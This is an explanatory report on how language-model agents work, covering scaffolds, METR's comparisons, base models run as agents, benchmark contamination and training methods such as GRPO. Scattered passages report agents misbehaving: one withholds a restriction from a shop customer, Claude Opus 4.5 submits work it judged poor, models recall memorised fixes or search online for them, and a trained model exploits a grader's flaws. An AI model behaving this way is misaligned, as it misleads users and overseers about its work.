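Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, compares the model's scores with and without thinking. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 80.6% of the problems when it could spend up to 64,000 tokens on thinking and 80.9% with thinking turned off. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 1,865 problems, the scores were 51.6% and 52.0%. On a version of SWE-bench with nine programming languages, both were 76.2%. Each figure is an average over five attempts, so thinking is unlikely to have had a large effect in either direction.

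A coding agent with thinking turned off can still reason in ordinary text between its tool calls, and that text stays in the context. Good results with thinking off therefore don't show that the agent no longer needs written reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models still write phrases typical of reflection when thinking is off, and *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) proposes ways to measure how much reasoning remains before the answer. For a cybersecurity test in the same system card, Anthropic turned thinking off but gave the model a tool for writing down thoughts between steps.

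A coding agent's actions can also replace part of its chain of thought. If the model writes and runs a small script to find out what a function returns, the result appears in the context, and the model doesn't have to trace the code in writing. Tracing code is the kind of symbolic step for which chain-of-thought is most useful.

The results for other kinds of agents are mixed. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on choosing the right tools from a large collection. Thinking improved some of the scores but not the overall performance. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 got better at perception and planning when they reasoned before each action, but worse at precise movements such as lining themselves up with an object. A plausible explanation is that planning a route can take several dependent steps,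 unlike turning a few degrees to the left.

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested five models as customer service agents in three scenarios: a shop, an airline and help with a phone. They gave each model a tool for private thoughts and forced it to use the tool before every step. Surprisingly, success rates fell in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and scenario and rose in the other 5, for an average loss of about two points. GPT-4.1 gained 8 points on the airline tasks and lost almost 8 in the shop. Two of the five models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, are reasoning models that can think without the tool, so forcing its use isn't quite the same as switching thinking on.

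One of the shop conversations suggests a cause. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the shop's system could only cancel whole orders. The agent without the tool explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent with the tool went over the request in its private thought, then asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the restriction, so the extra reasoning didn't help the customer decide. Li and colleagues found that a short instruction to tell users what they need to know largely made up for the damage.

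*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) also describes cases where agents' reasoning led them not to use a tool they needed.

In 2022, adding thoughts to the loop raised ALFWorld scores by 26 points. By late 2025, turning on thousands of tokens of extra thinking made no measurable difference to one of the best coding agents. These results don't contradict each other, because both the models and the tasks had changed and the later agent could still write as it worked. But they make part 2 harder to use, because how much an agent gains from extra thinking depends on its tools and task, and an excellent agent can gain nothing.

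### Tools and interfaces

The loop takes a dozen lines, and much of the rest of an agent's software determines what the model sees and what it can do. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) studied this in *SWE-agent*, an early coding agent, and argued that a language model needs an interface designed for it, much as a programmer benefits from a good code editor. Their interface showed 100 lines of a file at a time, kept search results short and rejected any edit that would have introduced a syntax error.

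With GPT-4 Turbo as the model, this agent solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 11.0% for the same model with only an ordinary command line. Removing the check for syntax errors lowered the agent's score to 15.0%. The agent scored 15.7% with no special search tool, but adding one that showed matches one at a time lowered its score to 12.0%, because the agent tended to page through every match.

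*Voyager*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), put much more software around a model. The agent played the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write small programs. It saved working programs in a library, asked GPT-4 to propose the next goal, and used another call to GPT-4 to check whether it had reached the last one. The researchers then removed these parts one by one. With goals in random order, the agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of items, and without the check it discovered 73% fewer. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs instead, the agent discovered less than a fifth as many kinds of items as it did with GPT-4. In this case, the agent needed both the software and the stronger model to do well.

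These results are from 2023 and 2024, when models were weaker and had less training in using tools. Later models may need less help. The top-scoring coding agents on SWE-bench Verified now often use little more than a plain loop with a command line, the setup in which GPT-4 Turbo did badly.

### METR's comparison of scaffolds

METR tested the value of more elaborate scaffolds in February 2026. It normally measures models in two general-purpose scaffolds of its own. One, which it also calls ReAct, is a plain loop that takes an action, shows the result and repeats. The other, Triframe, makes several calls to the model for each step: one for strategic advice, several to propose actions in parallel, and several more to rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

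Many people suspected that results from these scaffolds understated what the models could do. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex, and optimised them for their own models. Both products have long, detailed prompts that encourage the model to keep a to-do list. Claude Code can also start helper agents, called subagents, to search the code or plan the next steps.

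METR compared the scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task an agent completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To see how much chance affected the results, it resampled the data at random, with repeats allowed. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these bootstrap samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

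The agents in commercial scaffolds sometimes behaved in ways that didn't suit the test. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more work, although the test had no user to respond. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited how many times the agent could query a function, it used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results.

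METR names several limitations:

- The commercial scaffolds may use more tokens, and all the scaffolds for a given model originally had the same budget. METR repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.
- OpenAI has a version of GPT-5 specially trained for coding, GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in Codex. METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.
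- METR's adapted versions of Claude Code and Codex were "still rough around the edges". Small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might have improved their results moderately.

The GPT-5 result still leaves room for a large effect, such as a doubling of the time horizon. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for people who check in and correct the agent as it works, while METR's tasks involve no human, so the comparison gives little evidence of how useful the products are in an office. It does show that a capable model working alone can do as well with a dozen-line loop and decent tools as with a much more sophisticated product. METR had also seen no major improvements in earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

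### When the scaffold makes a large difference

METR's own 2024 evaluation of two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, is a counterexample. The models did no better than the best public model METR had tested before, but METR wasn't confident that it had found the limit of what they could do. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

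METR developed the Triframe scaffold for o1-preview, but it also suited some later models. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. When METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, it paired each model with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit it. A poor pairing might have made the commercial products look much better by comparison.

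It also makes low scores hard to interpret. When METR evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models, it spent about one working day per model trying to get the best performance, and warned that other scaffolds might do much better than Triframe. A poor result after one day could mean the model is weak or nobody has found the right scaffold. A good result is easier to interpret because it shows that the model can do the task with at least one scaffold.

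Recent models can still gain a lot from a scaffold if the task divides well. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on an internal set of difficult search problems, first alone and then as the leader of a team. The leader couldn't run searches itself, so it had to split up the problem, assign the parts to subagents and combine their answers. Alone, the model scored 74.8%. With subagents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, it scored 87.0%, and with other copies of Claude Opus 4.5 it scored 92.3%.

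Those gains are too large to dismiss, although some of them may simply come from doing more searches. Searching is easy to divide among agents because they can look in different places without interfering with each other. Fixing a bug is usually harder to divide because each step depends on the one before, which may be why METR saw no benefit from the subagents in Claude Code.

Even in this test, the model mattered at least as much as the scaffold. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all the subagents, the team scored 85.4% when Claude Opus 4.5 led it and 66.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Claude Opus 4.5 working alone also scored higher than the team made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

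Anthropic found a similar pattern on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires searching about 100,000 web documents. In one set-up, the scaffold deleted old search results to free up space in the context. In the other, the model could also save notes and read them again later:

| Model | Old results deleted | Notes added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.6% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.4% | 67.2% |
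| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 54.7% |

The notes added between 2 and 7 points, and the gap between the strongest and weakest models widened from 15 points to 18. The weakest model gained the least, although it had the most room to improve, perhaps because notes only help a model that writes down the right things. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

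## Running pretrained models as agents without further training

One way to test whether a loop is enough to turn a language model into an agent is to try it with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) put six base models into a coding scaffold and gave them only the task. Five of them solved nothing on SWE-bench Verified, including the base model behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose post-trained version solves 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 20.2%.

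Base models work poorly as agents partly because the record of an agent run contains tool outputs and user messages as well as commands, and a base model tends to write those too. When Yu and colleagues prompted one base model for an action, it continued in prose 47.9% of the time, and in more than half of those cases it made up a tool's output or a user message.

The same models could often write the fix itself. In another test, the researchers replayed a stronger agent's successful run, stopped just before the step that fixed the bug, and let each base model continue for up to three steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model found a working fix within eight attempts on 68% of 98 tasks. It had a lot of help, since the stronger agent had already done the investigation, but the result still suggests that the models scored zero mostly because they couldn't operate the scaffold.

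### A log for the model to continue

Qin and colleagues designed a loop around what base models can already do. Their method, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), presents the whole run as one document that logs thoughts, commands and outputs. A Markdown heading introduces each thought, and XML tags enclose each command and output. The method keeps the weights frozen and uses no system prompt or chat format.

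At each step, the log ends with a heading for the next thought, and the model continues from there. The scaffold stops the model as soon as it has written a complete command, so it can't make up the output. The rest works as in ReAct. A run ends when the model submits its work, reaches 30 steps or gets stuck in a loop.

To help the base models, the researchers began each log with three steps that an instruction-tuned model had taken on the same task. These steps showed the format and could also list the project's files or open a relevant one. The researchers checked that the steps didn't contain the fix, and avoided longer openings because some of those gave away parts of it.

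The other help was a single hint for each of two common failures. If a model submitted before changing any source file, the scaffold rejected the submission and returned a hint that the model had to edit at least one. If a model repeated the same command, the scaffold skipped the repeat and returned a hint to try a different approach. A second failure of the same kind ended the run.

### What six base models solved

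Qin and colleagues ran six base models eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the table, pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@8 is the share of tasks a model solved at least once in eight attempts. The last column gives pass@1 in OpenHands, another coding scaffold.

| Base model | Pass@1, SWE-agent | Pass@8, SWE-agent | Tasks solved in all eight runs, SWE-agent | Pass@1, OpenHands |
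|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 23.00% | 0 | 4.67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 24.20% | 0 | 4.00% |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% | 41.40% | 4 | 19.73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 46.60% | 16 | 32.95% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 56.20% | 67 | 39.23% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 59.40% | 82 | 37.52% |

For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo running in the original SWE-agent solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite in 2024. The two sets of tasks differ, but a 2026 base model with a few borrowed steps is clearly no worse than a post-trained model from the early days of coding agents.

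The base models also had some success on other tasks. Their pass@1 ranged from 12.50% to 26.69% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 14.64% to 29.44% on the document searches of BrowseComp-Plus.

The models were not reliable, though. Over eight runs, GLM-4.5 solved 207 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. The two weakest models each solved more than 100 tasks at least once, but neither solved any task every time. Someone who could check every result and keep the good ones would get much more out of these models than someone who had to accept the first attempt.

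The base model MiMo-V2.5 solved 16% of the tasks in all eight attempts and about 40% in none. If it had a 37.7% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 98% of them at least once and almost none all eight times. So chance doesn't fully explain its results, and even this base model was dependable on some tasks.

### The effect of the format and the borrowed steps

The format of the log made an enormous difference. On a random sample of 100 tasks, with three attempts at each, Qin and colleagues got these pass@1 scores:

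| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.00% | 42.00% |

JSON is a strict data format that many programs use to exchange messages. It has no natural place for loose reasoning, and code inside it needs extra symbols at every quotation mark and line break. Markdown and XML look more like the text and command-line logs in pretraining data. A researcher who had tried only JSON might have concluded that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could barely act.

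DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of zero is therefore weak evidence against part 1 of the claim. The score comes from running its base model in only one loop, and the model wasn't among the six that Qin and colleagues ran. It might succeed with a better format.

The borrowed steps are a more serious problem for part 1, because another model chose them. Qin and colleagues also tested the models on the same 100 tasks with fewer borrowed steps. With three steps, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 33% and MiMo-V2.5 solved 42%. With one step, they solved 27.67% and 32%, and with none, 24% and 28%. So these two models can start and finish some tasks by themselves. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 24% is also close to the 20.2% that Yu and colleagues found with a different set-up.

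These two models were the strongest of the six, so the weaker ones may depend more on the opening steps. It is also unclear why the steps help, because they demonstrate the format but may also lead the model towards the right file, which is part of the task. Opening steps from an unrelated task would show the format without pointing to the file. Bhambri and colleagues similarly swapped the examples in ReAct prompts. Which model supplies the steps seems to matter little, since new openings from GLM-5.3-Flash changed the scores by at most three points.

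### Before and after post-training

Qin and colleagues also compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions. These are percentages of runs, except that the second row counts only runs in which a test had failed:

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
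| Edited the code again after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Submitted the work explicitly | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Ran tests | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
| Left the code unchanged | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |

The base models already ran tests in most of their runs, but they were much worse at responding to a failed test and at finishing. Both models solved more tasks than they submitted, so in a good share of the successful runs the model fixed the bug but never submitted the fix. The benchmark's grader counts these runs as solved, but they would be less useful to someone waiting for the agent to finish.

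The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the base models ran in ASAP, with the borrowed steps and the hints, while the post-trained versions ran in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold. The extra help probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The post-trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B may also have underperformed, since Yu and colleagues list a published score of 69.2% for it. With that score, the gap would be 35 points instead of 15, but it would reflect a better set-up as well as post-training.

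The two base models failed in different ways. In a closer look at 100 tasks, MiMo-V2.5 ended a third of its runs without changing anything, often after a long and repetitive search, but 63.3% of the changes it did make were correct. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was quicker to edit but less accurate, with 43.6% of its changes correct. It often changed the wrong part of the program or broke something that had worked.

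A small amount of imitation training helped the weaker models most. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them in SWE-agent. Gemma4-26B-A4B rose from 7.12% to 18.70% and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 7.38% to 19.60%, while Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B each gained only about three points. The two Qwen3.5 models may have gained less because they had already learned much of the examples' content during pretraining. The protocols differ here too, and commercial post-training is much more extensive and usually includes reinforcement learning.

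### One model at nine points in its pretraining

Qin and colleagues could examine this more directly with a model of their own, because they knew what had gone into its training. The model has 30 billion parameters, and they tested nine checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Pretraining had five stages:

- Stage 1 was general text.
- Stage 2 added better data, including questions with answers and examples of following instructions, but no agent trajectories.
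- Stage 3 introduced trajectory-like data and lengthened the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.
- Stages 4 and 5 continued with trajectories and raised the length to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens.

By the end of stage 2, 97.06% of the model's tool calls were valid, up from 79.78% at the end of stage 1. The model could operate the scaffold, but it solved only 10.15% of the tasks. By the end of stage 3, it solved 27.30%, and the share of runs that produced a usable code change had risen from 36.33% to 63.88%. The last two stages raised the share of tasks solved only slightly, to 30.65%.

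The jump in stage 3 has at least two possible causes. The model may have learned how agents work from the trajectories, or it may have learned to keep track of a long log from the longer training texts. The stage 2 model had to handle logs longer than any text it had trained on, using a technique that extends the context window. Because stage 3 introduced both changes at once, this experiment can't separate their effects.

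An experiment at NVIDIA comes closer. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, studied midtraining, an extra stage between ordinary pretraining and post-training. They gave one of NVIDIA's models 100 billion tokens of midtraining with texts of up to 256,000 tokens, once with agent trajectories in the mix and once without. Then they fine-tuned each version, and the original model, in exactly the same way. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

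| Midtraining | OpenHands | Average of six scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 48.1% |
| Without agent trajectories | 60.5% | 49.9% |
| With agent trajectories | 63.5% | 59.8% |

Long texts without trajectories helped very little. Adding trajectories raised scores by 3 points in OpenHands and by almost 10 on average across the scaffolds. The trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds, including several used in the test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with particular formats. All the models had also been fine-tuned on agent tasks before the test, which may have hidden part of the benefit of longer texts. Even so, the trajectories probably explain a good part of the jump in stage 3.

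The checkpoints are also relevant to part 3 of the claim, that capability mainly determines performance. In the last third of stage 3, the agent score rose by 4.35 points, while the average on conventional tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning and code rose by 0.09. In the last third of stage 1, before the model had seen any agent data, the agent score rose by 2.23 points and the conventional average by 0.25. A model can evidently become a better agent with almost no change in its average on conventional tests.

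### How ordinary these base models are

Many recent models released as base models may already have had some training in how to act. Ordinary pretraining text contains very few agent logs, so developers produce them in bulk and add them in midtraining. Singhal and colleagues used over a million trajectories with about 30 million tool calls. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), this training comes early because large-scale reinforcement learning is often inefficient and unstable if the model hasn't already learned basic agent behaviour.

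Putting agent data into midtraining is common. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, the developers of GLM-5, Step 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 all do it. *MidTool* (2026) describes the GLM team as using such data too, so GLM-4.5, one of the six models in the ASAP study, may have been trained on it. For MiMo-V2.5, the nearest evidence is the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) on its predecessor. That model's pretraining emphasised whole code projects, proposed changes, problem reports and commit histories, which aren't agent logs but show how programmers get from a problem to a fix. About 5% of its midtraining data was synthetic reasoning.

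Yu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the only one of their six models to solve anything because it was familiar with agent formats. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation if DeepSeek's released base models include the midtraining that *Work Agents* describes, since those models would then have seen agent data and still scored zero. Perhaps their data used a format too different from the test's.

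Of the models whose training history is known, Qin and colleagues' own model at the end of stage 2 is the most ordinary. It had been trained on questions, answers and instructions but no trajectories, and it solved 10.15% with the borrowed steps and hints. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of the same size, scored a similar 7.38%. PaLM, an older base model from 2022, could play a household text game after two solved examples. On this evidence, general pretraining is enough for a weak and unreliable agent, if someone provides a suitable format and shows it how to begin. The scores above 30% probably owe a lot to agent data in the models' earlier training.

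### Tasks the models may have seen before

Base models' pretraining data may also contain the answers, because the original fixes for the problems in SWE-bench Verified are public. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found SWE-bench entries in large collections of web text of the kind used for pretraining.

In a February 2026 statement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option that the problem description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its chain of thought which version of the software had introduced it. Given another task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

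The research organisation Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark. It blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that came after the problem report. This keeps an agent from looking up the fix during the test, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. In the ASAP study, Qin and colleagues checked 24,000 runs and found only 17 in which a model seemed to search online for the original solution.

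*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much memorization contributes by disguising the tasks. The researchers reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug, without changing what the program did. The scores of four post-trained models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes did not lower success rates on tasks from after the models' release, so the scores fell because the models had been relying on familiar names and code, not simply because the work was harder.

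None of those four was among the six base models, and a weak agent may not lose as many points as a strong one. If the loss were similar, MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would still solve around 20% or more, but the scores of Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B could fall almost to zero.

Contamination is a bigger problem for measuring skill than for part 1. A model that remembers a fix has an easier task, but it still acts as an agent because it has to find the file, issue valid commands and make the edit. Yu and colleagues also provide some evidence from new problems by repeating their replay test on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks that its creators wrote from scratch. Starting just before the decisive edit, the ten base models solved between 2% and 38% of the tasks within eight attempts, and the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the most.

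## What training on reasoning steps and on actions adds

MiMo-V2.5's score on SWE-bench Verified was nearly twice as high after post-training, although the two set-ups differed. People often describe this kind of training as "step by step", a phrase that can mean at least four different procedures:

| Procedure | What goes in | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Finished solutions or trajectories | Every token of the example |
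| Process supervision | Solutions with a grade for each step | Steps with good grades |
| Outcome reward for a chain of thought | Problems with answers that a program can check | Attempts that end in the right answer |
| Outcome reward for an agent run | Tasks, tools and a test of the result | Runs that complete the task |

### Imitating solutions and trajectories

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, works like pretraining on selected examples, which can be written solutions or agent trajectories. For each token in an example, training adjusts the weights to make that token more probable given the preceding text. With trajectories, developers usually exclude tool outputs from the training loss. The model still receives them as input, but it learns to produce only the thoughts and actions. Otherwise, training would reinforce the base model's tendency to make up tool outputs.

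Most of the trajectories come from stronger models. *Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou turned the base model of Qwen3-8B into an agent. The team first trained it by imitation on about 2.4 billion tokens, including some 66,000 examples of fixing software. For programming puzzles, they collected wrong answers from Qwen3-8B, ran them, and gave the error messages to stronger models. They added the corrections that passed the tests to the training set, so the examples showed how to recover from the small model's typical mistakes. For the software tasks, removing trajectories that failed the tests made almost no difference. Perhaps the model was mostly learning how to work as an agent, which an unsuccessful run can also demonstrate.

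The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by imitation. The table compares both models with Qwen's own post-trained versions, with results in percent. The shop and airline tasks simulate customer service.

| Model | Shop | Airline | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Qwen's version | 35.7 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 8B, after imitation | 54.8 | 32.0 | 38.2 |
| 32B, Qwen's version | 40.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
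| 32B, after imitation | 59.8 | 37.5 | 55.2 |

The researchers conclude that the small model gained more. This is true in relative terms, since its score on SWE-bench Verified rose almost fivefold and the large model's rose 2.4-fold. In percentage points, however, the large model gained slightly more on SWE-bench Verified (32.2 against 30.2) and on the shop tasks (19.8 against 19.1), and less only on the airline tasks. The large model's starting score of 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified may also be too high. The comparison is supposed to use models with thinking turned off, but elsewhere the researchers list 18.8% for that setting and 23.0% with thinking on.

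These results matter for part 3 of the claim, that the underlying model's capability mainly determines how well the agent performs. The small model with agent training beat Qwen's version of a model four times its size on all three tests. But when the large model got the same kind of training, it beat the small one on every test, by 5 to 17 points. Training can therefore make up for a large difference in size, but only if the larger model doesn't get the same kind of training.

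The Kuaishou team also came close to directly testing part 2, the claim that the models that benefit from chain-of-thought are the ones that will work as agents. They took a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned long chains of thought from a DeepSeek model and trained it on the same agent examples. Its scores dropped on every benchmark, in most cases to about zero. The model wrote so much before each tool call that it kept reaching the 64,000-token limit without finishing the task.

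A small model can reason well in writing and still fail as an agent, even after training on trajectories. A different mix of training examples might have prevented this failure, though. Many of the best current agents run on reasoning models, so a model can have both skills.

### Grading each step

Imitation training weights every token of an example equally. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as separate feedback on each step, and outcome supervision as feedback that consists only of the total reward for a complete trajectory.

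Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on process supervision at OpenAI and reported it in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had a model based on GPT-4 write solutions to competition maths problems, one step per line. People then labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The training set contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

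One of the problems asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Suppose the steps in a solution are "Let x be the numerator," "5x = 2(3x − 7)," and "5x = 6x − 7." The first two steps would get positive labels and the third a negative one, because 2(3x − 7) equals 6x − 14. A label for the whole solution would show only that the final answer was wrong.

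The researchers used the labels to train a second model, called a process reward model, to estimate the probability that each step is correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. Three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of about 0.41, so one doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. They also trained an outcome reward model using only whether each solution had reached the right answer.

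To compare the two reward models, they had each one choose the best of many solutions to the same problem. The process reward model chose correctly on 78.2% of 500 problems, more than either the outcome reward model or a majority vote. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the vote. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison is a little unfair. In a smaller experiment that used identical solutions, with labels from the large reward model instead of people, process supervision still did much better than outcome supervision.

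This is good evidence that step labels produce a better checker. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so their results don't show whether step labels also produce a better problem-solver. They also mention that Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final performance between the two kinds of supervision on primary school maths.

Using step grades as rewards turned out to be harder. Human labels are expensive, and *VeriGate* (2026) describes how a model trained on a learned grader's scores can exploit the grader's flaws without reasoning any better. With agents, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is also often unclear whether a single action is correct, so the grader has to estimate this from what happens later. In the web shop example, searching the project for the tax rate was a good step because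 the rate was wrong, but the same search would not have helped if the bug had been somewhere else.

Step rewards may also be less necessary than they seemed in 2023. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model can get better at checking individual steps even when it is rewarded only for judging final outcomes correctly. To do that, it has to work out in its chain of thought which steps are valid.

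### Rewarding the final answer

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, made reinforcement learning on chains of thought famous. DeepSeek published far more about its method than OpenAI did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, with no imitation stage. DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

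The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. For each attempt i with reward rᵢ, it computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model attempts a question four times, and the correct answer is 12. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, which gives these advantages:

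| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training then changes the weights to make the tokens in the first attempt more probable and the tokens in the other three less probable. GRPO limits how much one update can change the model and usually adds a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of it.

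If three of the four attempts had been right, each would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore has a stronger effect than a common one. If all four attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

Every token of the first attempt gets the same advantage, even if some of its steps were useless or wrong. This works because useful steps tend to occur more often in successful attempts, but the pattern emerges only over many attempts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO with process supervision, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow.

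The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than older methods, because GRPO compares an attempt only with others at the same question. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

Even so, reinforcement learning of this kind depends heavily on what the model can already do, because the model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn anything about correctness. If it solves a question once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time. At one success in 10,000 attempts, this falls to 0.16%.

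During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although its post-training included no examples of this.

The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Training that rewards only the final answer does not specifically encourage readable reasoning. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model to imitate thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for staying in one language. That reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems.

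### Rewarding a whole run

Training an agent this way requires more infrastructure. The software starts several copies of a task, each in its own isolated environment. The model acts in each copy until it submits its work or runs out of turns. A test then checks the result, and GRPO compares the runs. The reward applies to every action in a run, including which file the agent opened, whether it ran the tests and when it stopped.

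A single reward may now have to cover 50 actions, and at first very few runs succeed. The Kuaishou team therefore started with the model that had already learned from imitation. They also favoured tasks of suitable difficulty, and among programming puzzles, they kept only those the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For some tool-use tasks with a single known sequence of correct calls, they rewarded each call separately. This gives much more feedback, but an agent gets no reward for finding another valid solution.

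Reinforcement learning added less than imitation had. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 38.2% to 40.4%, then fell to 39.4% when the team merged separately trained models into one. Scores rose from 54.8% to 56.7% on the shop tasks and from 32.0% to 41.5% on the airline tasks. The software training was short, and performance on held-out tasks began to decline after about 40 steps. These results therefore don't show how much a large company could gain from much longer training on many more tasks.

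### New ability or better reliability

R1-Zero may have improved because training taught it new ways to reason, or because training made it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Researchers can roughly distinguish these explanations by giving both models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, measures reliability at k = 1 and shows which problems a model can solve at all when k is large.

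*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

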